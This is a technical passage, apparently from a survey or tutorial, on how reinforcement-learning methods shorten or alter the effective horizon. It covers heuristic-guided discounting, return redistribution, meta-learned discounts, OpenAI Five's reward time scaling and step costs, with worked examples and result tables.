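Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with SAC as the learning algorithm. They first tuned SAC on each task and used its best discount as γ, then tuned the schedule for λ, and finally ran 30 new random seeds per method. The settings they arrived at show how much of the horizon the guess replaced:

| Task | γ | First γ′ | Horizon in steps | λ during training |
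|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, sparse reward | 0.9 | 0.45 | 10 → 2 | constant |
| Hopper | 0.999 | 0.949 | 1,000 → 20 | constant |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.980 | 100 → 50 | constant |
| Swimmer | 0.999 | 0.949 | 1,000 → 20 | rises to 1 |
| Humanoid | 0.99 | 0.891 | 100 → 9 | rises to 1 |

In Reacher, a robot arm has to move its tip to a target and gets a reward of −1 per step until the tip arrives. The researchers wrote the guess by hand, mostly as −100 times the distance to the target. SAC struggled to learn the task, with or without a shaping bonus based on the same guess, while HuRL quickly reached the best performance.

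For the other four tasks, the researchers learned h from recorded data. They saved 50 policies from different stages of an earlier SAC run, used them to collect about 500,000 steps, and trained a network to predict the returns. The HuRL agents and their main competitors also started from a policy that imitated the same data. HuRL learned faster overall, but the gain on HalfCheetah was small, and on Swimmer it may have settled on a worse policy than its competitors.

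HalfCheetah is also where tuning picked the highest available λ, 0.99, so HuRL changed the task least there. The guess may have been poor, or the long horizon may not have been the main difficulty. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The guess and the shorter horizon probably both mattered. Agents that used the same kind of schedule with h set to zero did no better than SAC with the imitation start, so a lower discount alone was not enough. On Hopper, raising λ above 0.98 made HuRL worse, even though a higher λ brings the task closer to the original. In Tessler and Mannor's sweep on Hopper, a training discount of 0.95 gave less than a fifth of the best score. With a learned guess, almost the same discount worked best, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

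Shaping with the learned guess did worse than SAC with the original rewards. Cheng and colleagues blame the change in the scale of the values, to which SAC is sensitive, and the fact that shaping leaves the learner's horizon long when it could be shorter. They didn't test these two explanations separately.

On three of the five tasks, the best schedule never raised λ, so the agents trained on the altered objective to the end, and the claim that HuRL eventually solves the original task did not apply to them. The data for the learned guesses also came from agents that had already trained on the same tasks. HuRL is therefore attractive when such data already exist, but the experiments don't show that it saves effort when someone has to collect them first.

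In a harder test, the researchers used HuRL with PPO on the 16 Procgen video games, where the agent sees only images and each episode takes place on a new level. They used the same settings for all games, did not train the agents by imitation first, and learned the guess from policies of widely varying quality. Over 20 runs per game, HuRL improved on PPO in half of the games and roughly matched it in most of the others.

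### Generalized advantage estimation as shaping

Many people who train agents with PPO already use a form of this method without thinking of it as a change of reward. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced, starts from the critic's prediction error at each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is a shaped reward, with the critic's value V as the potential. The advantage of the first action is then the sum

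A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

which is the return of the shaped rewards at a discount of γλ instead of γ. Most of the V terms cancel, as in the proof of the shaping theorem, and what remains is

A = −V(s₀) + Σₜ (γλ)ᵗ [rₜ + (γ − γλ)V(sₜ₊₁)]

The sum is the return that HuRL would use if the critic were its guess. The first term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect how the actions rank.

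In the two-path task with γ = 1 and λ = 0.2, an untrained critic that predicts zero everywhere gives advantages of 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. The agent learns to go left, exactly as if its discount were 0.2. A critic that has learned the optimal values gives advantages of −1 for left and 0 for right, and the agent learns to go right.

With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, which Cheng and colleagues also used for PPO, the combined discount is about 0.94. The agent directly counts rewards over only about 17 steps and relies on the critic for the rest. It relies on the critic much more heavily when the only reward comes at the end, as in much language-model training. At γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a final reward 100 tokens away has a direct weight of 0.6%, so the critic has to supply nearly all the signal for early tokens.

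Unlike HuRL's h, which stays fixed, the critic keeps learning, so it can improve with more data. It learns at the full discount γ, and if it correctly predicts the current policy's returns, the later errors average zero and λ introduces no bias. However, the critic still has to predict returns over a long horizon, and HuRL shortens that horizon too.

### Fixed data and rising discounts

Geng and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Their method, HUBL, blends a heuristic into the recorded rewards and lowers the discount to match, and an existing offline algorithm then trains on the altered data. Shortening the horizon is particularly useful offline because the agent can't try an action to check its estimated value, so errors that build up through a long chain of estimates go uncorrected. A heuristic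 based on recorded returns avoids that chain, but it also reflects how well the recorded policies acted.

Agents that can still explore can also start with a discount of zero and raise it. Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, did this with a simulated robot arm that had to push a puck into a slot with walls on three sides. They first trained a value function for short pushes of up to 10 centimetres. For the full task, they added one human-designed demonstration from each starting area. A state's potential is high if a short push can bring the puck to a point on a demonstration, and higher if that point is near the end.

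The bonus always uses the task discount γ, while the training discount rises linearly from 0 to γ. Using separate discounts makes the method equivalent to HuRL, with the potential as the guess. At first the agent follows the potential, and by the end it is solving the original task.

The researchers also prove that following the potential greedily will reach the goal, though not necessarily by the shortest route, if three conditions hold. From every state, some point on a demonstration must be within range of the short-push value function, which is a demanding requirement. The function must peak only at its target, and some action must always raise it by at least a fixed percentage. The function does not have to predict the number of steps correctly.

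Agents with the bonus completed the task in about 30 steps, whereas the demonstrations took about 100. The rising discount's contribution is much less clear. The table shows success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten agents per entry. The "stored demonstrations" agents could also learn directly from the demonstrator's actions.

| Agent | One start area | Two start areas | One area, 3D camera data |
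|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | 88% | 95% | 93% |
| Bonus, rising discount | 69% | 76% | 95% |
| Bonus, stored demonstrations | 99% | 77% | 94% |
| Bonus, stored demonstrations, rising discount | 99% | 76% | 95% |
| Stored demonstrations only | 30% | 47% | 85% |

Koprulu and colleagues report that raising the discount can speed up learning substantially, but in these comparisons it never raised the final success rate by more than two points. In two of them the average success rate was 19 points lower. The medians were almost the same (98% and 94% with the rising discount, against 98% and 95% without it), so a few agents failed badly while most did about as well as they would have otherwise. With ten agents per entry, that could be chance. It could also result from changing the objective during training, because value estimates learned at one discount are wrong at the next.

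### Recognising a bad guess

The altered rewards contain the guess, so only the original rewards can show whether it is good.

The designer can find some errors in h before training starts by computing r + γh(s′) − h(s) for recorded steps. If h were exact, this quantity would average zero for optimal actions and less than zero for all others. If every action tried in some state has an average far below zero, either the data contain only bad actions for that state or h is too high there. In the two-path task, a guess of 3 after going left gives 0.5 + 0 − 3 = −2.5 for the only available action, so the guess must be wrong. A guess that is too low on the best route is harder to detect, because the data may not include that route.

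During training, the most useful comparison is with an agent that has the same low discount but a guess of zero. With γ′ = 0.5 and the guesses of 3 and 2 from the earlier table, the agent goes left, while an agent with a guess of zero goes right. If the agent with the nonzero guess performs no better, the guess isn't helping, and if it performs worse, the guess is misleading it. If the agent lingers in states with a high h but collects little of the original reward, h is probably too high in those states.

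Poor scores can also come from the learner. To check, the designer can repeat the two-policy comparison from the section on measuring look-ahead, using a low and a higher λ instead of two discounts and starting from states that the low-λ policy visits during whole episodes. If the low-λ policy scores better on its own task but worse on the original rewards, the problem is the guess h, and the designer can improve h or raise λ. Raising λ eventually removes the bias, but Cheng and colleagues caution that a bad guess can slow learning in the meantime. They leave open how to adjust λ automatically to the quality of the guess.

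## Learning a replacement reward from experience

HuRL and the exact transfer formula both require an estimate of the reward still available from each state. A designer without this estimate can start from the agent's own episodes, because the undiscounted total reward of an episode is easy to compute once it ends.

### Ranking trajectories by their totals

Tessler and Mannor call their method reward tweaking. It repeats four steps:

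1. The agent plays an episode and stores the states and original rewards.
2. The algorithm samples pairs of stored trajectories and adds up the original rewards of each, without discounting.
3. It adjusts a surrogate reward function r̃ so that the trajectory with the higher total also has the higher discounted sum of surrogate rewards.
4. The agent trains on r̃ at a low discount γ′, without using the original rewards.

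Let G̃ᵢ be the discounted sum of surrogate rewards along trajectory i. If trajectory i has a higher original total than trajectory j, the loss for the pair is

−log [exp(G̃ᵢ) / (exp(G̃ᵢ) + exp(G̃ⱼ))]

In the two-path task at γ′ = 0.2, the original rewards make left worth 0.6 and right 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.80. Raising the last reward on the right from 2 to 5 makes right worth 1.0 and lowers the loss to 0.51. (The published formula lacks the −log. Anyone who minimised it as printed would rank the trajectories backwards.)

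### What the existence proofs cover

Tessler and Mannor prove in two ways that a suitable surrogate exists. One proof uses the exact transfer between discounts from the previous section. The other simply sets

r̃(s, t) = r(s)/γ′ᵗ

The agent's discounting multiplies this by γ′ᵗ, which restores every trajectory's original total. This surrogate reward must depend on time, because it has to be larger for the same state the later the agent reaches it. The transfer formula must also depend on time if the task has a deadline, since a state's value then depends on how many steps remain. The experiments with neural networks therefore include the remaining time in the state.

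The second proof doesn't show that the surrogate makes learning easier. At γ′ = 0.9, the surrogate multiplies a reward at step 100 by about 38,000, so the agent again faces the full undiscounted problem, including its noise. The surrogate also doesn't meet all of the algorithm's requirements. The algorithm compares pieces of trajectories that start at different steps, and it discounts each piece from its own start. A piece that starts at step 10 with an original total of 2 therefore gets a surrogate sum of 5.7, which ranks it above a whole trajectory with a total of 3.

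At a discount of 0, no surrogate reward that depends on state and time can rank every trajectory correctly. Suppose an agent in state A can go to B and then to C or D, or go straight to E. Entering B, C, D and E gives rewards of 0, 2, −1 and 1, so the routes ending in C, D and E total 2, −1 and 1. The correct ranking therefore puts the route to E between the two routes through B. But with a discount of 0 only the first surrogate reward counts, and both routes through B have the same one, so no other route can rank between them.

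Surrogate rewards can still recover the optimal policy, which is a weaker requirement than ranking all trajectories. For example, rewards of 2 for B, 1 for E, 2 for C and −1 for D lead a fully short-sighted agent to B and then to C.

Random outcomes cause a different problem because the algorithm compares individual runs. In the earlier coin-flip example, changing the reward kept all the runs in the same order but still made the worse gamble look better.

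### A puddle and a one-legged robot

In Tessler and Mannor's grid world, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the right-hand wall, except that a step in a puddle in the middle gives −0.5. For an agent in the puddle, two −1 steps from the wall, leaving has a return of −(1 + γ′), where γ′ is the discount factor, and staying forever has a return of −0.5/(1 − γ′). Leaving is therefore better only if γ′ is above about 0.71. Tessler and Mannor report a critical discount of about 0.7 for the grid. Below it, an agent with the original rewards stays in the puddle and ends with a total reward of −11, while the best possible total is −6.5.

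With surrogate rewards for a discount below the threshold, even an agent that considered only the next reward found the best route. However, these rewards came from the exact formula, so the grid example shows what a good surrogate looks like but doesn't test whether the ranking loss can find one.

The Hopper experiment does test that. The algorithm learned the surrogate from pieces of at most 100 steps, although episodes last up to 1,000, so the surrogate had to extrapolate. All scores are undiscounted, and those for the original rewards come from the earlier sweep:

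| Training discount | Original rewards, mean | Tweaked rewards, mean | Tweaked rewards, best seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 | 1,754 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 | 1,140 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 | 3,071 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 | 3,572 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 | 3,097 | 3,622 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 | 3,579 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 | 3,228 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 | 1,771 |

Tweaking more than tripled the mean score at a discount of 0.97. But at every discount below 0.99, its mean stayed below the 3,190 that ordinary training reached at 0.99. At 0.99 itself, tweaking raised the mean by 7%, which is within the variation between seeds. So the method mainly compensates for a discount that is too low, and a designer who can raise the discount should try that first. Tweaking also takes much more computing time, though it needs no extra experience. Tessler and Mannor suggest that later training runs could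 reuse a learned surrogate, but they didn't test this.

### Paying out changes in a prediction

A ranking of whole trajectories contains little information about which step made the difference. Return redistribution looks for that step with a predictor. In the method of Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, a neural network predicts after every step what total the episode will end with. The new reward for each step is the change in this prediction. At the end, a correction pays the difference between the actual total G and the last prediction. If gₜ is the prediction after step t, the new rewards add up to

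g₁ + (g₂ − g₁) + … + (g_T − g_{T−1}) + (G − g_T) = G

Suppose an agent can pick up a key at step 1 and reaches a door at step 50. Without the key, the door stays shut. With the key, the lock opens 80% of the time and the agent gets a reward of 10. An accurate predictor says 8 after the agent picks up the key and 0 if it doesn't:

| Episode | Original reward | New reward, step 1 | Steps 2–49 | Step 50 |
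|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, lock opens | 10 at step 50 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Key, lock jams | 0 | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| No key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After step 1, the expected future reward is zero in every case, because 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call such a redistribution optimal. They prove that the expected immediate reward then equals the original action value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the agent can learn which action is best by averaging immediate rewards.

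This also removes the need for a long horizon. At a discount of 0.9, the original reward makes the key worth 8 × 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.05. If picking up the key carried a penalty of 0.5, the agent would leave it. With the new rewards, the agent immediately gains a net 7.5 for picking it up.

### When redistribution keeps the optimal policy

In an undiscounted task, redistribution doesn't change the total reward of any episode, so it doesn't change the expected return of any policy. The optimal policies therefore stay the same even if the predictor is bad. The sum above is potential-based shaping with γ = 1. The prediction is the potential of the history so far, and the final correction sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode.

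The guarantee does not extend to a lower training discount. Suppose the predictor wrongly raises its estimate by 3 when the agent looks at a painting at step 10, then lowers it by 3 at step 50. Without discounting, the two changes cancel, and the error only makes learning noisier. At γ′ = 0.9, the later correction reduces the return from step 10 by only 0.04, so looking at the painting still adds almost 3. A designer who uses redistribution to train with a short horizon therefore relies on the predictor's accuracy.

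The same applies to a learner that treats the immediate reward as the full value of an action, as one version of RUDDER does. Other versions estimate the remaining future reward and correct for it.

Even an accurate predictor is accurate only for the current policy. If the agent learns to oil the lock so that it never jams, the key becomes worth 10 and the predictor has to be retrained. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that convergence to an optimal policy is hard to prove, because learning can settle on a stable solution that isn't optimal.

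A predictor can also be accurate at the end of an episode and still be useless for assigning credit. If the agent's inventory shows the key throughout, a network can base its prediction on the inventory at the door and give the pickup no credit. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network the differences between consecutive steps. The network is an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step and tends to change its prediction only when it stores something new. A network that evaluates each state separately makes a slightly different error each time, and each change in the error becomes a spurious reward. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes an implementation that trains the predictor on every partial episode as well as on complete ones, which also makes it less likely to delay changes in its prediction until the end.

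### How well redistribution works

RUDDER did best on small tasks designed around delayed rewards. In one of them, the right first two moves give an immediate reward of −50 and a reward of 150 at the end of a 20-step episode, while any other start gives an immediate reward of 50. RUDDER learned this task much faster than temporal-difference methods. It also beat potential-based shaping, even though the researchers derived the potentials from RUDDER's reward redistribution. Its advantage grew as the delay got longer.

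The evidence from 52 Atari games is weaker. RUDDER had a higher average score during training than PPO in 32 games and a higher final score in 29, close to the 26 expected by chance. It improved scores considerably on four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards, with three seeds per game. They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive promptly, because training the LSTM takes extra time, and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

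Later researchers tried simpler ways to divide the return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes three. The first spreads the return evenly over all steps. This would give 0.2 per step in a successful key episode, so the key step can be distinguished from the others only by averaging over many episodes. The second fits a reward for each state and action so that the rewards add up to the return as closely as possible. The third fits these rewards using a random sample of steps, which reduces computation. Fitted rewards add up to the return only approximately, so without a final correction like RUDDER's, the optimal policy may change. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the reward among cooperating agents as well as over time, and uses potential-based shaping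 to keep the optimal policies.

### Redistribution for language models

Language-model training usually has no discount and rewards only the finished answer, which is the setting RUDDER's theorem assumes. Recent methods no longer need an LSTM because a language model can itself estimate how close a partial answer is to success.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, split a model's written reasoning into segments. After each one, they compute how likely the model is to produce a known correct answer and a reference solution. The changes in these probabilities determine how much credit each segment gets. They compared this with GRPO, a common method that gives all tokens in an answer the same credit, using a model with 4 billion parameters:

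| Mathematics test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

These gains are promising but small. Each year's two AIME exams have 30 questions in total, so even the largest gap there is fewer than two questions. Training with RREDCoT took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, and the method needs a reference solution or another hint about how to reach the answer.

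The claim that RREDCoT keeps the optimal policy is also doubtful. Ielanskyi and colleagues state that the shares must add up to 1, but in this experiment they divided each change by the sum of the changes' absolute values. Changes of 3 and −1 then become shares of 0.75 and −0.25, which add up to 0.5. Each token also gets credit only for its own segment and none for later ones. As with RUDDER, ignoring later segments is correct only if the redistribution is accurate.

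Agents that search the web or use other tools wait even longer for a reward, because they can make dozens of tool calls before answering. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a frozen copy of the model can predict the correct answer after each call. The remaining gap, d, is roughly the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. A call that changes the gap from d to d′ receives a reward of log(d/d′). Halving the gap always gives a reward of 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02.

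These credits add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent can't collect more by adding pointless searches. But the sum still depends on where the search ends (in shaping terms, the final potential isn't zero), so an agent can earn credit for finding the right evidence and then give a wrong answer. Tao and colleagues also keep the ordinary reward for a correct answer, which limits this problem but doesn't restore the guarantee. They average each credit with those of the next few calls, so that a search gets some credit for the useful page it leads to. They acknowledge that, with this averaging, the intermediate gaps no longer cancel exactly.

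On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed set of documents, training with TRACE raised one model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a larger model's from 8.4 to 42.6. Both gains are measured against the untrained models, so they include the effect of reinforcement learning itself.

According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), RED estimates each token's contribution from the internal activity of an existing reward model. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses a language model to explain the outcome of an episode, then moves the reward to the events named in the explanation. This can work with little experience of the task, but only if the explanation is right.

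### Smoothing rewards over time

Some agents learn a model of their environment and practise inside it, so they have to predict rewards. A rare reward is hard to predict at exactly the right step. If the true reward is 1 and the model predicts it one step late, the squared errors add up to 2. Predicting no reward gives an error of only 1, so the model learns to leave the reward out.

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before training the model. The weights add up to 1, and a discount correction keeps the return the same. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 10 that moves two steps later has to become 10.2. The paper's printed smoothing code leaves out this correction, but the omission matters little over a few steps.

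The guarantee depends on the direction of the smoothing. Lee and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same if each new reward uses only past rewards and the state includes the history. Their proof writes the smoothing as potential-based shaping, so the rule about the end of an episode applies. Suppose the smoothing gives the agent 70% of a reward at once and the rest later. A reward of 10 that ends the episode then counts for only 7, while a reward of 8 in the middle counts for nearly 8. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to give the agent the remainder at the end.

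If the smoothing also uses future rewards, the model has to give the agent part of a reward before the agent has earned it. The right amount depends on what the agent will do next, so the proof no longer applies.

Smoothing in both directions nevertheless worked best on three simulated tasks with a robot arm, a robot hand and a wheel loader, with three seeds each. On Crafter, a survival game, it improved the prediction of 15 of 19 kinds of reward but made the agent play worse than without smoothing. Lee and colleagues suspected that the model was predicting rewards that never came. A follow-up on Crafter supports their explanation, since smoothing with only past rewards did best and smoothing with only future rewards did worst.

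### Letting training choose the return

An algorithm can also leave the rewards alone and learn how to add them up. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the training discount while the agent learns:

1. The algorithm updates the agent on one batch of experience with the current discount.
2. It evaluates the updated agent on a second batch with a fixed reference discount.
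3. It calculates how a slightly different discount in step 1 would have changed the result in step 2, and moves the discount in the better direction.

The table shows median scores on 57 Atari games, where 100% is human performance. Games began either from positions reached by human players or after a random number of idle moves.

| Training discount | Human starts | Idle starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.99 | 144% | 192% |
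| Fixed at 0.995 | 212% | 257% |
| Learned, reference 0.99 | 233% | 281% |
| Learned, reference 0.995 | 268% | 276% |

Raising the fixed discount by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 gave much of the improvement. Learning the discount, with 0.995 as the reference, scored 56 points higher than that fixed setting on human starts and 18 points higher on idle starts. The agent also needs the current discount as an input to its networks, because otherwise its value estimates lag behind as the discount changes. Without this input, the score on human starts fell to 183%, below the score with a fixed discount of 0.995.

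Meta-gradients are not guaranteed to find the optimal policy for the task. Tessler and Mannor point out that the reference discount defines what counts as an improvement, so an agent with a reference of 0.99 still optimizes a discounted objective. In the Atari experiments, the algorithm also accounted only for the discount's effect on the next update, not over a long run of training.

The objective used to learn a discount matters even more when the discount can differ between states. An algorithm that simply minimises the temporal-difference error can do so by lowering the discount, which reduces the influence of uncertain later values on the target. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that one such method pushed the average discount to 0.9, the lowest value allowed, in all three test environments. They instead choose each state's discount so that a one-step estimate matches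 a multi-step return calculated with a separate reference discount. With SAC, this raised the score on a simulated humanoid from 5,371 to 6,908, but on a navigation task the gain in reward was within the variation between runs. Their convergence proof covers small problems with fixed discounts, and it concerns the policy that is optimal under those discounts, not under the original task.

Researchers still use meta-gradients to tune single settings, as *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with a coefficient in the policy update. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the entire update rule, as a neural network, from the experience of many agents in different environments. The resulting rule matched or outperformed leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, including games it was not trained on. Such a rule need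 not contain an explicit discount, so a designer has to test the agents' behaviour to find out how far ahead they look.

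## Charging for time: step costs, random endings, time-weighted and centred rewards

A designer can end episodes at random, shrink rewards as an episode goes on, or subtract a fixed step cost from the reward at every step. These changes take much less work than learning a surrogate reward or training a network to redistribute returns. A step cost can lead to very different behaviour from discounting, though people often treat all three changes as interchangeable with it.

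### Discounting as a chance of ending

Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all, but the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, whatever the agent does. The agent collects the reward at step t only if the episode has survived t chances to end, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected total is therefore

E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

which is the expected discounted return of the original task. Every policy has the same value in both versions, so the optimal policies are the same too. The average episode lasts 1/(1−γ) steps, the usual figure for the horizon.

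Random endings match discounting only on average. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 at step 20 always contributes 8.18 to the discounted return. With random endings, the agent gets the full 10 in about 82% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Discounting gives the same objective with less noise, so random endings are useful mainly for methods that have no discount setting, such as a search that only compares total scores.

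The code also has to treat a random ending as a real one, with no rewards afterwards. If the learner treats it as a time limit and adds an estimate of the last state's value, the extra discounting disappears. If the learner also discounts future rewards, its discount factor is multiplied by the chance of continuing. A 1% chance of ending at each step and a discount of 0.99 act like a discount of about 0.98, which halves the horizon from 100 steps to 50.

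Endings can also replace discounting as a way to correct wrong value estimates. Baldan, Gurke and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions*, explain that with γ below 1, each full round of Bellman updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Without discounting, errors still shrink over several rounds if every policy has some chance of reaching a final state from every state.

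Without discounting, an error in the value estimates may never go away if the agent can avoid the end forever. Suppose it can move back and forth between two states, and leaving from one of them gives a reward of 2. From early data, the agent wrongly estimates this reward as 3, so both states get a value of 3. Later data correct the reward estimate, but each state still leads to the other, which has a value of 3, so neither value falls. With γ = 0.99, the false value would shrink by 1% per round and drop below 2 after 41 rounds. Baldan and colleagues instead multiply all values in each round by a factor slightly below 1 that slowly approaches 1. This works like a discount that fades out, and under suitable conditions the estimates converge to the correct undiscounted values.

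### Different discounts in different states

The chance of ending can also differ between states. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a task with a separate discount γ(s) for each state is equivalent to a task with one discount and an extra exit. The single discount is the highest of the separate ones, γ_max. At each step from state s, two things can happen:

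- With probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max, the agent moves to a dead end where all rewards are zero, and gets nothing for the step.
- Otherwise it continues as usual, and its reward for the step is multiplied by γ_max/γ(s).

Multiplying the chance of continuing, γ(s)/γ_max, by the discount γ_max gives the intended discount, γ(s). The larger reward makes up for the steps on which the agent exits and gets nothing. If γ_max is 0.99 and a state has a discount of 0.9, the agent exits from there 9.1% of the time and otherwise gets 1.1 times the usual reward. A simulator can do this without knowing the transition probabilities, because it only has to draw a random number at each step to decide whether the agent exits.

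A low discount acts like an exit, so an agent that faces mostly penalties will seek out states with low discounts. If the next state has a value of −10, it contributes −9.9 to the value of a state with a discount of 0.99 but only −9 to that of a state with a discount of 0.9. This side effect matters for any method that lets the discount vary between states, as AdaGamma does.

### Weighting rewards by the clock

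A designer can get the effect of a lower discount by multiplying the reward at step t of an episode by gᵗ, with g below 1. An agent with discount γ that has reached step t then faces a remaining return of

gᵗ[rₜ + (γg)rₜ₊₁ + (γg)²rₜ₊₂ + …]

The factor in front is the same for all actions, so the optimal behaviour is the same as with the original rewards and a discount of γg. In the two-path task with γ = 1 and g = 0.2, left gives rewards of 0.5 and then 0.1, while right gives 0 and then 0.4. The agent goes left, just as it would with a discount of 0.2. Values of g above 1 make the agent look further ahead. Tessler and Mannor's surrogate r/γ′ᵗ is the case where g = 1/γ′.

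Learning still differs from learning with a discount of γg. The action gaps are also multiplied by gᵗ. At g = 0.99, they are 0.7% of their original size by step 500, so a network trained on whole episodes will fit early decisions much better than late ones. As with Tessler and Mannor's surrogate, the network needs the time as an input. The updates also still use γ, so errors can build up over the longer horizon.

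### The time scaling in OpenAI Five

OpenAI used weights of this kind in OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward function with many parts, such as rewards for gold, experience and destroyed buildings. The training code multiplied every part except the reward for winning or losing by

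0.6^(T/10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. The weight is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and 0.10 after 45, a typical length for a game.

The characters become much stronger during a game, so late play produces far more reward than early play. Berner and colleagues argue that without the scaling, learning would concentrate on the late game. If rewards per minute grow by two thirds every ten minutes, the factor cancels the growth exactly. They offer no experiment to support the choice.

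The program chose an action 7.5 times per second, so ten minutes is 4,500 steps and the factor per step is 0.6^(1/4500), or about 0.99989. On its own, that would give a horizon of about 20 minutes. The training discount was lower. OpenAI's web page on the project says that γ rose during one training run from 0.998, a half-life of 46 seconds, to 0.9997, a half-life of five minutes. These figures are consistent with the step length. They correspond to horizons of 67 and 444 seconds, since the half-life is about 69% of the horizon. The paper gives a wider range for the whole project, from 60 to 840 seconds. The combined horizon for the scaled rewards is shorter:

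| Horizon from the training discount | Horizon for the scaled rewards |
|---|---|
| 60 s | 57 s |
| 180 s | 156 s |
| 360 s | 276 s |
| 840 s | 490 s |

The scaling made almost no difference at the shortest horizon but cut the longest by more than 40%.

The reward for winning kept its full size, so no single discount describes the agent. Before scaling, the reward is 4.5 for destroying a third-tier tower and 5 for winning. After 40 minutes, the tower reward has fallen to 0.58, while the reward for winning is still 5. The scaling therefore shifts the agent's priorities towards winning as the game goes on, which a lower discount would not do.

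In the earlier *Dota Reward Function*, dfarhi (2018) gives the same factor but says it applied to all rewards. A win after 45 minutes would then be worth only 28% as much as one after 20, so the agent would have a strong reason to win quickly and to delay a loss. Either OpenAI later changed the rule or the note is imprecise. The paper is the better guide to the system that beat the champions.

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second discount horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate rose up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, with diminishing returns. But a second agent, trained from scratch in the final version of the environment, never used a horizon longer than 360 seconds and still won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, so the last increase, to 840 seconds, was unnecessary. Both agents also used generalized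 advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, so they directly counted rewards over only about 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds.

In a smaller test, the researchers rewarded only winning and losing, with a horizon of one hour. The agent learned much more slowly but came to beat a hand-written program consistently. It seemed weak early in the game but coordinated its fights well towards the end. This fits the concern that early play is harder to learn, but it doesn't test the time scaling, because the agent also lacked the other rewards.

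### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every policy, so nothing changes. In a task that can end, an episode of N steps gains

c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

which is larger for longer episodes. A positive constant therefore pays the agent to stay, and a negative one pays it to leave.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the exit is five steps away. At γ = 0.9, leaving is worth −4.1 and staying forever is worth −10, so the agent leaves. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the reward for each step becomes 1. Leaving is now worth 4.1 and staying forever is worth 10, so the agent avoids the exit.

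A reward for reaching the exit can fix this if it is above 9. At γ = 0.99 it would have to be above 99, because a more patient agent values staying more. Raising the discount factor without raising the exit reward may therefore stop the agent from finishing its task.

Such shifts can easily happen by accident. Rescaling rewards from a range of −1 to 0 to a range of 0 to 1 adds 1 to each reward, and software that subtracts the average reward also shifts them by a constant. A shift is harmless if every episode has the same fixed length, since the agent can't change how often it receives the constant.

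To add a constant c to every reward safely in a task that ends, the amount added on the last step must be c/(1−γ) instead of c. An offset in a shaping potential needs the same correction. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, the last step gets an extra 20. Leaving is then worth 15.9 and staying 10, the same difference of 5.9 as before the shift.

### What a step cost charges for

A step cost is a negative constant that the designer adds deliberately so that the agent hurries. Discounting a reward at the goal also makes an agent hurry, and for short tasks the two are nearly the same. With a goal reward of 1, a discount of 0.99 takes off about 0.01 per step at first, so it resembles a step cost of 0.01. The table compares the returns for longer episodes, using the step cost without any discounting:

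| Steps | Success, step cost | Success, discount | Failure, step cost | Failure, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 200 | −1.00 | 0.13 | −2.00 | 0 |

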